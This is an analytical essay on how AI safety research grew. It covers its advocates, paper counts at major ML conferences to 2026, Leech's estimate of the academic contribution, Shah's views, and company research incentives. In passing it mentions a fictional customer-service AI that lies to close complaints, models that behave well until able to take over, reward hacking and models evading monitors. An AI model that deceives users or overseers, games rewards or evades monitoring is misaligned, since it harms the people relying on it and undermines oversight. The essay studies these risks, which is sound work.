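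Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge argues in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) that activism spurred the growth of research fields, and he calls the Puerto Rico conference a landmark event. His evidence includes the research groups that appeared soon afterwards, such as OpenAI in 2015, CHAI in 2016 and the AI Now Institute in 2017, which studies AI's social effects. Most of these groups followed a burst of organising, but they also followed the rapid progress in machine perception that impressed Selman.

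Belfield also counts campaigners and staff of non-governmental organisations as members of the "AI community", along with researchers and engineers. This definition is reasonable for explaining the community's political influence, which is his purpose, but it makes his evidence hard to use here because it doesn't distinguish a field that organises itself from one that outsiders push. When Google employees forced the company in 2018 to give up a contract to analyse military drone footage, the pressure came from inside, whereas much of the pressure in the case of FLI came from a physicist and two technology entrepreneurs.

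Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, holds that AI safety began outside academia because mainstream AI researchers were sceptical. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), he suggests that some did not know the literature or knew only weak versions of the arguments, and that expertise in a field such as computer vision doesn't make someone an expert on safety. He also suggests that AI researchers had careers and funding to protect, and reports that some senior researchers worried that a paper on deliberately malicious AI might harm their field's funding.

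Yampolskiy is right about the effort to control superhuman AI, which the Singularity Institute had been working on for eight years when the AAAI panel first met. But he overstates how dismissive the panel was. He uses it as an example of outright denial of AI risk, and his quotation stops just before the sentence in which Horvitz and Selman say that research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. His claim fits machine ethics badly, because computer scientists and philosophers at universities started that field.

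### Did the advocates make things worse?

Some critics think the advocates put researchers off, and there is some evidence for this. The panel thought the warnings were overhyped, and Horvitz compared some technologists' hopes to the Rapture, the Christian belief that the faithful will be taken up to heaven. AI researchers may have wanted to distance themselves from such people, as cryobiologists did from cryonics. The institute dropped the word "Singularity" in 2013, and *Concrete Problems* succeeded with a much more modest framing.

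But researchers were dismissive long before there were any advocates. Samuel rejected Wiener's warning forty years before the Singularity Institute existed, and Weld and Etzioni's sober technical paper attracted few followers. The alarm also gave AAAI a reason to hold its panel. It probably made some people more hostile and others more attentive. Selman's account suggests that the state of the technology mattered more than either effect.

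The more serious charge is that the advocates sped up the development of AI. The Singularity Institute wanted to build superhuman AI before it became mainly a critic of other people's plans. Its prize and donor network helped people who went on to lead DeepMind. Musk and Sam Altman helped start OpenAI in 2015 after describing AI as a grave threat to humanity. Former OpenAI staff who were worried about safety founded Anthropic in 2021. Both companies' models are now among the most capable.

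We can't simply attribute these companies' work to the advocates, because Google and others were investing heavily in neural networks anyway. But if the advocates brought powerful AI forward by even a year or two, safety researchers had that much less time to work. Judging whether the trade-off was worthwhile would require knowing how much the early companies' interest in safety improved the research and how much faster the technology developed.

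### A world without Yudkowsky and Bostrom

In a fictional history written in 2025, Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist. Google, Microsoft and some Chinese companies develop language models more slowly, as dull but profitable office software. When a customer service system learns to close complaints by lying about visits from engineers, the company buys a monitoring tool. Around 2026 a few laboratories begin to fund research on keeping systems to their intended objectives, because misbehaviour costs them money. The companies then discover how capable bigger models are and scale up very fast, and by 2028 they have handed many decisions to systems that nobody knows how to control.

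The story's author says that none of this is evidence. It is an argument against assuming that AI companies would have cared about safety by default, or that a later start would have left more time to prepare.

One reply is that, at least until 2025, such a world would have looked much like ours, with AI perhaps six months to a year behind. Films about robot uprisings, philosophy courses on thinking machines and Kurzweil's forecasts had already made the ideas familiar to anyone interested in technology. Many people were also looking for ways to use faster computers, so someone else would have introduced the founders to the funders. The story's author answered that this treats technology as inevitable. Companies largely neglected solar power for a couple of decades when there was little excitement or demand, and a company's founders can influence its priorities for years.

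The two sides disagree mostly about the speed of AI development and which companies lead it, and less about safety. The reply accepts that without Yudkowsky and Bostrom there would have been less attention to possible disaster and less research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.

Without outside prompting, research on fairness, adversarial examples and the interpretability of medical systems would almost certainly still exist, because its founders had their own reasons for doing it. Inverse reinforcement learning would exist too, though perhaps mainly as a way to train robots. There would have been much less research in 2018 on controlling machines more capable than people. Wiener, Good and the AAAI panel had all identified the problem, but almost nobody in academic AI had made a career of working on it.

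## What AI researchers have published on safety, 2019 to 2026

The leading machine learning conferences accepted nine papers on controlling or understanding very capable AI in 2019 and about a thousand in 2026. Several teams have counted AI safety papers and all found fast growth, but their totals for overlapping years range from a few hundred to about 45,000 because they define safety research differently.

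The longest year-by-year count covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading conferences, have accepted since 2019. A language model sorted each paper by title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety, ethics and fairness, general capabilities, or a class for truthfulness, reliability and explanation. The safety class, which covers work on the most advanced models and on models that pursue unintended aims, contained 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent. The last column of the table gives the shares that Silva and Oduro report for a wider set of ten conferences.

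| Year | Safety papers | All papers accepted | Safety share | Share at ten conferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% | – |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% | – |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% | – |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% | – |

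The conferences themselves grew more than fourfold, so if safety had kept its 2019 share, they would have accepted about 40 safety papers in 2026. The share instead rose 25-fold, but 2019 had only nine safety papers, and a few more or fewer that year would change this figure a lot. Since 2023 the share has risen about five and a half times. The 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS, which meets in December, but including it would probably not change the percentage much because the three conferences have had similar shares.

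Silva and Oduro counted 34 papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, with the sharpest rise between 2023 (160) and 2024 (580). The two counts agree closely, but they may share the same mistakes, because both used models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and sorted papers into nearly the same four classes. Silva and Oduro also ran a model from another family on a sample of papers. The two models agreed on 98 percent of them about whether the paper was about safety or ethics at all, and on 85 percent about whether that concern was central enough to count. The 85 percent figure is only moderately good, because most papers passed the second test and two models would often agree by chance. The growth looks the same with or without that test.

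### Who wrote the new papers

The three-conference count also included a full-text search of the safety papers for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. The search found links in five of the nine papers from 2019 and in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text was available. About 800 of the 945 papers added to the yearly total therefore had no detected link.

In 2019, five of nine papers had a link to the organised safety community, which is too small a sample to say much about that year. Over the whole period, about 600 of some 2,300 papers had such a link. The share was roughly a third before 2026 and 16 percent in 2026. The organised safety community is publishing more every year, but researchers outside it have increased their output much faster.

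A field that depends on subsidies can look just like one that attracts researchers on its own, so it matters who brought in the newcomers. Most of them seem to have come without a safety organisation's help. Donors' names are also rare in the papers' acknowledgements. Open Philanthropy appears in 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. Together, the three appear in at most about 6 percent of all the papers.

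The true number of links must be higher. The search covered only organisations on a prepared list, affiliations on the first page and the first part of the acknowledgements, so it could miss a mentor thanked in an appendix. But for half of the 2026 papers to have a link, the search would have to have missed 327 linked papers and found fewer than a third of those that exist.

Influence that leaves no trace in a paper is a bigger problem. Like the microbiologist who read a campaigner's book, a doctoral student may choose her topic because of a public warning or a charity's course. If her university pays her salary, her paper will count as unlinked. The absence of a listed funder shows only who did not pay for a paper directly, not why the author chose the topic.

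Some of the detected links are also not outside influence. The list includes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with authors on 107, 74 and 51 papers, and these authors are working AI researchers. It also includes Mila, the Montreal institute that was already a leading AI group before it received safety grants. An author with a safety grant might have written the same paper without it. The count of 150 linked papers is therefore a minimum for ties to the safety community, but it is weak evidence of how many papers exist because of that community.

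### How the definition changes the total

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that maps research, tried to include everything commonly called AI safety or security. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 such articles appeared between 2018 and 2023, only about 2 percent of AI research, and that yearly output grew 312 percent. The estimate covers journals and many other outlets, so the conferences above account for a small part of the total.

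The field looks much older under a similarly broad definition. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched databases for papers up to 2019 on eleven topics that included explainability, fairness and privacy. More than 3,000 of the papers they found had "machine learning" as a keyword, and one of the most popular journals was *Expert Systems with Applications*. They found strong growth from 2015, mostly in explainability. Far fewer papers dealt with two topics closer to the early advocates' worries: whether people can interrupt a system, and reward hacking, where a system finds an unintended way to score well.

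Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, object to treating AI safety as mainly about preventing human extinction. They think this view puts off researchers who care about safety but doubt the extinction argument, and that it hides decades of ordinary engineering. In November 2023 they searched for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", added papers cited in influential work, and kept 383 after reading through the results. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrong labels in the training data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, which includes systems that resist correction.

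Their evidence shows that many people do useful safety engineering without thinking about superintelligence. It is a weaker guide to what the field mostly studies, because the search terms partly determined the results. Statisticians have long called a method "robust" if outliers have little effect on it, so a search for that word will find a lot of work on outliers.

The number of safety papers counted at the same conferences can depend heavily on the definition used. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) filtered 102,329 papers with keyword lists and then a language model, and kept 6,442 on safety or ethics. Silva and Oduro later checked 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety. By their narrower definition, only 27 percent were safety research. They put 31 percent under reliability and 32 percent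 under general machine learning, including some that used words like "conservative" or "safe" in a purely technical sense. The two teams agreed on 81 percent of the ethics papers, so safety seems much harder to define than ethics.

The narrow definition also affects how fast safety research appears to grow. Silva and Oduro classify a paper on tricking a language model as safety research, but a paper on tricking an image classifier with altered pictures as reliability research. A researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2024 would therefore be newly counted as a safety researcher while doing much the same kind of work. Something similar happened to toxicologists when "ultrafine" particles became "nano", although chatbots can do more harm than image classifiers. Nobody has measured how much of the growth comes from such moves.

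### What the papers are about

The table gives the number of papers on the main topics in two counts. The three-conference count runs to 2026, and Silva and Oduro's count covers ten conferences from 2020 to 2025.

| Topic | What researchers do | Three conferences | Ten conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out how a model reaches its answers | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | Train models to behave as people intend | 457 | 398 |
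| Adversarial robustness | Make models resist misleading inputs | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming | Attack models to find their weaknesses | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | Block harmful requests and answers | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise work that people cannot easily check | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test whether models could, say, help make weapons | 55 | 11 |
| Monitoring | Watch models for signs of trouble | 53 | 18 |
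| Scheming and deception | Study models that hide their aims | 34 | 14 |
| Control | Limit the harm from a model that is trying to cause it | 9 | 2 |
| Model organisms | Build misbehaving models in order to study them | 5 | 3 |
| Biorisk | Study help with biological weapons | 3 | 1 |

In both counts, a few topics make up nearly three-quarters of the papers. Some borders between topics are arbitrary. For example, the counts differ a lot on red-teaming and adversarial robustness when these are counted separately, but hardly at all when they are combined.

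Very few conference papers directly study control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biorisk, the dangers that advocates and AI companies cite most often when they explain why safety matters. Silva and Oduro found only 28 papers on these four topics combined in six years. The three-conference count is higher, at 101, partly because it includes 2026.

Specialists would choose a different mix of safety research from what the three conferences publish. In *Expert Survey*, 53 experts rated 105 areas of technical safety and security research. The areas they rated most promising included better oversight of AI agents and tests for specific dangerous capabilities, such as weapons, hacking and deception. Yet tests for dangerous capabilities account for about 2 percent of those conferences' safety papers.

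Part of this gap comes from where people publish. The counts leave out workshops, preprints, company reports and blog posts, where much of the work on control and dangerous capabilities appears. Some results on biological weapons are also unsafe to publish. Interpretability may help with several dangers, including deception, so a paper can be useful against a danger that its abstract doesn't mention. Still, young academics get more credit for a conference paper than for a blog post, and a topic that is nearly absent from conferences is a risky choice for someone who needs a job.

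The papers also rely on a narrow range of evidence. Almost 94 percent of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count use automated metrics, about 1 percent study people, and 0.8 percent draw on systems in use. Only 11 percent of the safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics abstracts. Benchmark scores are easy to obtain and compare, so researchers can write papers about them quickly, but it is unclear whether a better score means less harm once millions of people use the model.

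Few people check the results independently. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an outside replication, audit or attack on its central claim. Nine did discuss their own limitations seriously, and four reported worst-case results. The study can't establish much, because it covers only ten papers and one person coded them. The test is also harsh, since nobody has usually had time to replicate a paper before it appears. A fairer test would look at the same papers two years later.

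### Why the growth came when it did

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers. Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes in November 2023.

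Conference deadlines help a little in separating these explanations. Researchers submit papers to ICLR in September, to ICML around the end of January and to NeurIPS in May. Most of the 2023 papers were therefore well under way before ChatGPT appeared or soon after. The 2024 papers were the first whose authors had had plenty of time to work with it, but those authors had also heard the warnings of 2023, so the dates fit both explanations. The government institutes had barely opened when researchers submitted the last of the 2024 papers, so the institutes can explain little of that year's jump, though they may have helped later.

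In Silva and Oduro's count, work on attacking, defending, constraining and testing models grew from 18 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 60 percent in 2025. All of this work is far easier with a capable language model to experiment on. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and whether it would accept correction, doesn't require a model. Its share fell from 17.6 percent to 0.6 percent over the same period, because it went from about six papers to about eight while the field as a whole grew nearly fortyfold.

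The opportunity model fits what happened much better than alarm alone does. Language models gave researchers something to test, a way to measure the results and a large audience. If alarm alone had brought people in, some should have gone into the theory of superhuman agents, since the public warnings were largely about such agents. The warnings may still explain a small part of the growth, because frightened researchers will pick problems they know how to solve, and scheming and dangerous capabilities hardly existed as conference topics before the warnings.

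Safety papers may also bring more credit than the usual incentives against such work would imply. ETO found that the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. A few very famous papers could account for much of this difference, and the broad definition of safety used here includes popular topics such as explainability. Still, the difference suggests that researchers who moved to the more fashionable kinds of safety research were not sacrificing their careers.

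### New money

Grants for safety research have grown too. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation started by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, announced $10 million for safety research the same month. That July the British government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund with £15 million from public, private and charitable sources. New backers including OpenAI had brought the fund to about £27 million by February 2026, when it announced its first grants.

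None of this money can explain the growth in 2024. The Alignment Project made its first grants after the deadlines for every conference in the count, so their effects may show up in papers from 2027.

These sums are large for the field, but changing what scientists study is expensive. Myers estimated that it takes roughly $4 million to get a biomedical researcher to change direction by 30 percent. At that rate, $40 million would redirect ten people by that much. AI researchers would probably switch for less, and many already work on related topics. A funder who pays for another interpretability paper is likely to get one that somebody would have written anyway. The same money would probably add more in control or dangerous-capability testing, which conference authors are not taking up on their own.

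### Two communities

AI ethics research has grown alongside safety research but mostly apart from it. Silva and Oduro counted 318 ethics papers in 2020 and 1,213 in 2025, while ethics' share of all papers stayed between 5 and 7 percent. Safety overtook ethics in 2025. Only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at the three conferences devoted to ethics and society.

Roytburg and Miller found that, among authors with at least two papers, 83 percent of collaborations were between people in the same camp, safety or ethics. Of the possible pairs with one author from each camp, 16.9 percent could be connected through a chain of up to five collaborations, compared with 21.5 percent if the camp labels were assigned at random, so the separation is real but not extreme.

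They describe the remaining connections between the safety and ethics camps as fragile, because the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the two. The figure is 53 percent when the camp labels are assigned at random. Collaboration in the whole area therefore depends on a small number of well-connected people, and the split between safety and ethics adds only a little to that dependence. About half of the authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both sides.

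The two groups disagree about priorities. Many ethics researchers think that talk of future catastrophes takes money and attention from people whom AI is harming now. Some engineers reply that demands for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a system. The paper counts give limited support to the ethics researchers' complaint. Ethics research did not shrink as safety research grew, although its share at the machine learning and language conferences fell to 4.2 percent in 2025. Still, it might have grown faster if safety had been less fashionable, and paper counts don't measure who gets government attention.

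The separation between safety and ethics research leaves gaps in what the safety literature covers. Silva and Oduro point to several studies showing that toxicity filters and alignment training can harm racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. Ethics researchers did this work and published it as ethics, so a safety researcher who reads only safety papers could easily miss these side effects of safety measures.

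### What researchers say they want

Most AI researchers wanted more safety research well before they published much of it. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. About 70 percent thought safety research should have a higher priority than it did. In a similar AI Impacts survey in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the figure was 69 percent, up from 49 percent in 2016.

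At the three main conferences, safety papers made up 1.0 percent of all papers in 2022 and 1.5 percent in 2023. The number of safety papers then more than tripled in a year, with no comparable change in opinion just before. Researchers who favour safety research may prefer that others do it. The surveys therefore fit poorly with the simple view that fields correct themselves because concern leads directly to research.

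*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 78 percent of the AI experts who took part agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, Bostrom's point that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to protect itself. The experts who worried least also knew least about such concepts. Learning more might make them worry more, but they may also have read less because they found the risks implausible.

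AI researchers can look much less worried when a survey asks them a different question. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked 4,260 of them in mid-2024 to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3 percent named existential risk, and 4 percent named alignment or control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 percent, followed by other misuse, misinformation and jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the earlier survey for treating researchers as forecasters and asking them for the probability of extinction. They conclude that most researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology.

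The survey's open question let researchers answer in their own words, but the results count only first choices. Someone who puts misinformation first may still think extinction is a serious risk and want much more research on it. Fewer than 8 percent of the people invited took part, and those who did may differ from the rest. The survey is good evidence that researchers have many different worries, but it doesn't reliably show how much safety research they want.

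Their answers can still be compared with what the field publishes. Misinformation was the main worry for 8.8 percent of researchers, and the opacity of AI models for 3.8 percent. Yet Silva and Oduro found 187 papers on misinformation and public discourse, which they class as ethics, and 761 on interpretability. Not everyone who answered the survey was a conference author, and misinformation may need laws or better journalism more than machine learning papers. But interpretability also suits the skills of people who build models, and they can study it at their computers.

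Opinion may have moved since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. However, researchers can want companies to slow down without planning to work on safety themselves.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They say competition puts each company under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Signing a statement is easier than changing one's research, and the signers are self-selected, so they don't represent all their colleagues. But they know the work firsthand, and they don't expect their companies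 to solve this problem without outside prompting.

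## Whether safety work done for other reasons is enough

In 2020 there were so few dedicated AI safety researchers that a small by-product of ordinary AI research could have contributed as much to safety as all of them did. Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* that it probably had.

### Leech's argument

A review of the dedicated safety research published in 2019 covered about 110 researchers and 50 paper-sized pieces of work, while Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists were working on AI.

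His next premise is that some research on making AI more capable also makes present-day systems safer. If noise in the input can reliably break a system, the system is dangerous and not very useful, so fixing this makes it safer and more capable.

The disputed premise is that some research on present-day safety will also help control far more capable systems. Leech defended only the weak claim that at least some of the work will carry over. For example, research on making models transparent was already popular with academics, and it was a core part of six of the eleven proposals for aligning advanced AI that the safety researcher Evan Hubinger had recently summarised.

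Leech thought academics might eventually do far more safety research than effective altruists, but he did not conclude that there was enough of it. He thought the field was still tiny compared with the investment in more capable AI, and that it probably deserved as high a priority as before.

He estimated the share of academic AI research that helps with long-term safety, SR, as follows:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

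C is the share of AI research that aims at greater capabilities, and S is the share that aims at short-term safety. CS is the share of capabilities research that also helps with short-term safety, and SL is the share of short-term safety research that also helps with long-term safety. The first term covers capabilities research that turns out to be useful for safety, and the second covers research that aimed at safety from the start. Leech also assumed that a unit of this work was 80 percent less effective than a unit of dedicated work.

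Suppose there are 90,000 academics, which is within his range. The other inputs here are invented: C is 90 percent, S is 2 percent, CS is 5 percent and SL is 10 percent. Then

SR = (0.90 × 0.05 × 0.10) + (0.02 × 0.10) = 0.0065

That is 585 researchers. After the 80 percent discount, they are equivalent to 117 dedicated researchers, slightly more than the 110 in the review. Over two-thirds of this contribution comes from people working on capabilities.

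The table changes only SL.

| Short-term safety research that also helps in the long term (SL) | Relevant academics | Equivalent in dedicated researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 59 | 12 |
| 5% | 293 | 59 |
| 10% | 585 | 117 |
| 30% | 1,755 | 351 |

SL appears in both terms, so the answer is proportional to it, and nobody has measured it. Leech acknowledged that if long-term safety is a separate kind of problem, the relevance of mainstream work could be close to zero. The discount is also easy to confuse with SL. Someone who thinks academics mostly miss the point might choose both a low SL and a high discount, counting the same doubt twice.

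### Do researchers need to aim at the problem?

Buck Shlegeris, who later worked on AI safety at the nonprofit Redwood Research, gave Leech about a 30 percent chance of being roughly right about the relative contributions. He thought alignment probably requires "really focused attention", and that people trying to do something else would not help much with some of the core problems. He guessed dedicated researchers did about 70 percent of the work, weighted by value.

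In the worked example, Shlegeris's figure would make the academics equivalent to about 47 dedicated researchers, a discount of 92 percent. The disagreement is smaller than it first seems, because people outside the dedicated field would still contribute nearly a third of the value. His more important point is about which problems they help with, which a total can't show.

Shlegeris also noticed a tension in Leech's evidence. Leech had listed nine useful academic contributions from about two decades, including inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial training. He then named two pieces of dedicated work from 2019 alone that seemed more significant. Leech replied that the nine were just the ones he knew. He agreed that it would be better to weight work by its value than to count people, and asked whether anyone knew of a review that did so. Looking back on the essay, he decided that "the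 numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

Another commenter, Vojta, asked how much less useful research becomes when the researcher doesn't know about the danger. Vojta wrote that the loss might be 10 percent, but that 98 percent would not be too surprising either. In the example, a 10 percent loss leaves 527 dedicated researchers, and a 98 percent loss leaves 12. Vojta thought a large loss would be a reason to explain the danger to academics, since small changes in their aims could then be very valuable.

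Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours pointed out that nearly every cause gets accidental help. Another commenter added that the existence of a huge academic field studying animals would be an odd reason to say animal welfare is not neglected. Leech accepted that accidental help would not change how causes rank if they all got the same amount. But he thought safety researchers still needed to know the absolute amount, and in particular whether to expect "a giant wave of thousands of smart people".

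Leech forecast that academics would do more safety research, and part of that increase has happened. The leading conferences accepted about a thousand safety papers in 2026, most of them with no detected link to a safety organisation, so his forecast has held up well. His estimate of how much academics were already contributing in 2020 is still hard to check.

A field's safety research can grow and still fall short if safety requires solving several problems. One commenter distinguished between safety problems that can substitute for each other and problems that must all be solved. If two methods of supervising AI do the same job, it hardly matters that one is neglected. But suppose two separate problems must both be solved, and the chances of solving them are, to invent numbers, 90 percent and 10 percent. The chance of solving both is then 9 percent. More work on the first problem can raise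 this to 10 percent at most, while raising the chance of solving the second to 50 percent would raise it to 45 percent. Even a very large number of academics will achieve little if they crowd into the first problem.

### Shah's case for optimism

In 2019, Shah estimated a 90 percent chance of avoiding extinction, mainly because he expected AI progress to be gradual. He told AI Impacts that AI systems would probably fail in smaller ways before they failed catastrophically, and that researchers would then fix the underlying problem. He found it hard to imagine AI causing extinction without deceiving people, and would be very surprised if nobody had caught an earlier system deceiving people.

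He gave fairness as an example of researchers responding to a problem. Someone noticed that AI systems were unfair, and a great deal of research followed. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, which he considered right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example shows that AI researchers respond to visible problems, but it is weaker evidence that they do so without outside prompting, because journalists had helped make the unfairness visible.

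Shah's 90 percent estimate also assumed that the AI safety field vanished but its existing work and conscientious AI researchers remained. He was not estimating the outcome in a world where nobody had ever warned about AI risk. He put the chance of doom at around 70 percent if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, though he said he was very confused about what such a world would look like.

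Shah compared his views with those of three other relative optimists in the Alignment Newsletter. All four expected machine learning researchers to try to fix the problem as the evidence for it grew. The economist Robin Hanson thought it was worth having perhaps a hundred people work on the problem, but that most effort would be wasted until it was clearer. Adam Gleave, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, said he would worry less if AI researchers did more relevant work without prompting, which they have since done. Paul Christiano thought AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10 percent, and that a concerted effort could halve the loss.

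One reader of the newsletter objected that machine learning researchers tend to patch problems until something seems to work. The reader's example was a type of image generator that produced sharp, convincing pictures but could leave out whole classes of image. Researchers had switched to measures on which it did well, and most later attempts to fix the gaps felt like hacks. Shah replied that researchers behave this way when the results don't immediately matter, and asked for a case where a patch had caused real harm. The request is fair, but nobody could meet it for the patches that matter most, which work on today's models and will fail only on much more capable ones.

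Another reader worried that one careless developer might cause a disaster even if everyone else took the problem seriously. Shah found this worry more convincing if progress was sudden. When progress is gradual, no single developer gets far ahead of the rest, and everyone has longer to see the evidence.

He was also less worried than most safety researchers about races between developers. He thought hurrying was a bad trade for everyone, because it gives a company or country slightly more power and slightly increases the risk of extinction. He would worry more if developers disagreed about whether the risk was real. But developers who agree about the risk can still race, because a company that expects its rivals to go ahead regardless would give up power by slowing down alone, without making anyone much safer. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* described this kind of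 pressure.

In an interview that 80,000 Hours released in June 2026, Shah, by then head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, still thought catastrophic misalignment was unlikely and that nobody had a compelling argument that it would happen by default. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can.) For example, he expected companies to train models on tasks lasting at most a week or a month, which he thought was more likely to teach them to cheat for a quick reward than to plan a takeover.

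He accepted that researchers might see some failures too late. At some point AI systems will go from being unable to take over to being able to, and a system that knew this could behave well until it was strong enough. Safety methods would have to keep working after that change. He also took little comfort from how well today's models behave, since his original worries were about systems whose reasoning people can't follow. The head of Resolution, a new nonprofit that pursues neglected research, was less reassuring in a June 2026 interview with Reed. He thought the companies' plans could work but that nobody had a strong argument that they would.

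Shah knows a lot about how one company handles safety, though he also has a stake in thinking that it does so well. He works on safety for a living and thinks the danger is plausible enough to justify a lot of deliberate work, so his optimism gives little support to the idea that safety work done for other reasons would be enough.

### What companies have little reason to study

Companies have strong commercial reasons to solve some safety problems. Leech quoted an argument by the researcher Ben Garfinkel about a house-cleaning robot. If rewarded only for removing dust, the robot might throw out dusty valuables or rip open a cushion to get at the dust inside. Nobody would buy it until someone found a better way to tell it what people want. Similarly, one of Leech's readers was installing AI systems in hospital radiology clinics. His team had to build extra models to detect unusual scans and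 check that each image showed the right body part.

Leech noted that this incentive could also be a liability if companies did just enough alignment work to make weak systems work, then used those systems to build stronger ones. *When is AI safety research harmful* describes a similar danger, in which a little safety work makes it profitable to release systems that seem safe at first but later prove unsafe.

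Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 by type of research. They also asked whether each type would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. The table gives their counts and the main incentives they identified.

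| Area | Papers | Incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | 31 | Makes chatbots much more helpful |
| Interpretability | 19 | Impresses recruits and may help to improve models |
| Robustness | 10 | Allows sales for high-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Satisfies regulators, but a failed test looks bad |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Limits on it may make AI agents less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | Makes answers more reliable |
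| Safety by design (new kinds of AI that are safer from the start) | 2 | Slow and speculative |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Helps with privacy law |
| Model organisms (misbehaving models built for study) | 1 | May alarm the public and create legal liability |
| Safety of many AI systems interacting | 0 | Hard to say whose fault an accident is |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 | Little publicity value, but no serious obstacle |

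Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting model organisms, interactions between AI systems and safety by design. The problem is clearest with model organisms, because a company that builds a deceptive model to study it may produce evidence for stricter regulation. If its product later causes harm, a court may also find that the company knew of the danger. A company might avoid this research because it can reveal bad news, even though that is part of what makes the research valuable.

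The counts are rough because they miss unpublished work and most papers whose first author worked elsewhere. For example, DeepMind had done relevant research on interactions between AI systems, but none of it met the study's criteria. The analysis also leaves out what a company's staff care about. Anthropic researchers pioneered work on model organisms although the company had little commercial reason to support it. But academics have not made up for the weak commercial incentive, and model organisms are nearly absent from the leading conferences.

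Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would take up research on control if outsiders showed that it was promising. Shah later told Wiblin that Redwood's work on control was probably the most useful outside research his team had seen. He expected control to become the main argument, in the medium term, that Google's Gemini models were safe from misalignment. Google had always planned to monitor its models, but Redwood worked out how to test whether the monitoring would catch a model that was trying to evade it. So a company can have enough incentive to adopt a safety method without having enough to invent it.

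It is less clear whether interpretability needed outside prompting. In the comments on *The AI people have been right a lot*, one reader doubted that the safety movement had made much difference, because companies had a market incentive to understand their models anyway. That incentive would explain why companies study interpretability now, but not when they would have started without the movement.

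Companies that want to make their models safer also struggle to do it. According to Shah, a model such as Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change that improves safety can unexpectedly make something else worse, so a company can make only a few safety improvements at a time. He advises outsiders to treat companies as apathetic rather than hostile, and to show exactly what to change and why it won't harm the product. In the last year or two, his team has most needed engineers who can put known ideas into practice. If he is right, a few people who can get one good idea into a product may improve safety more than another hundred papers would.

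Companies have good reasons to run safety evaluations on their models, but they also have a motive to make the tests easy. Delaney and colleagues recommend that governments and philanthropists fund tests regardless of how many the companies run. Outside reviews can find weaknesses in a company's own assessment. In February 2026, Anthropic assessed how far AI was automating its research, relying partly on a survey about model use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the company's report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). The survey was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk, and the report did not account for the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research at an earlier stage than the one it considered.

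### Do academic papers help?

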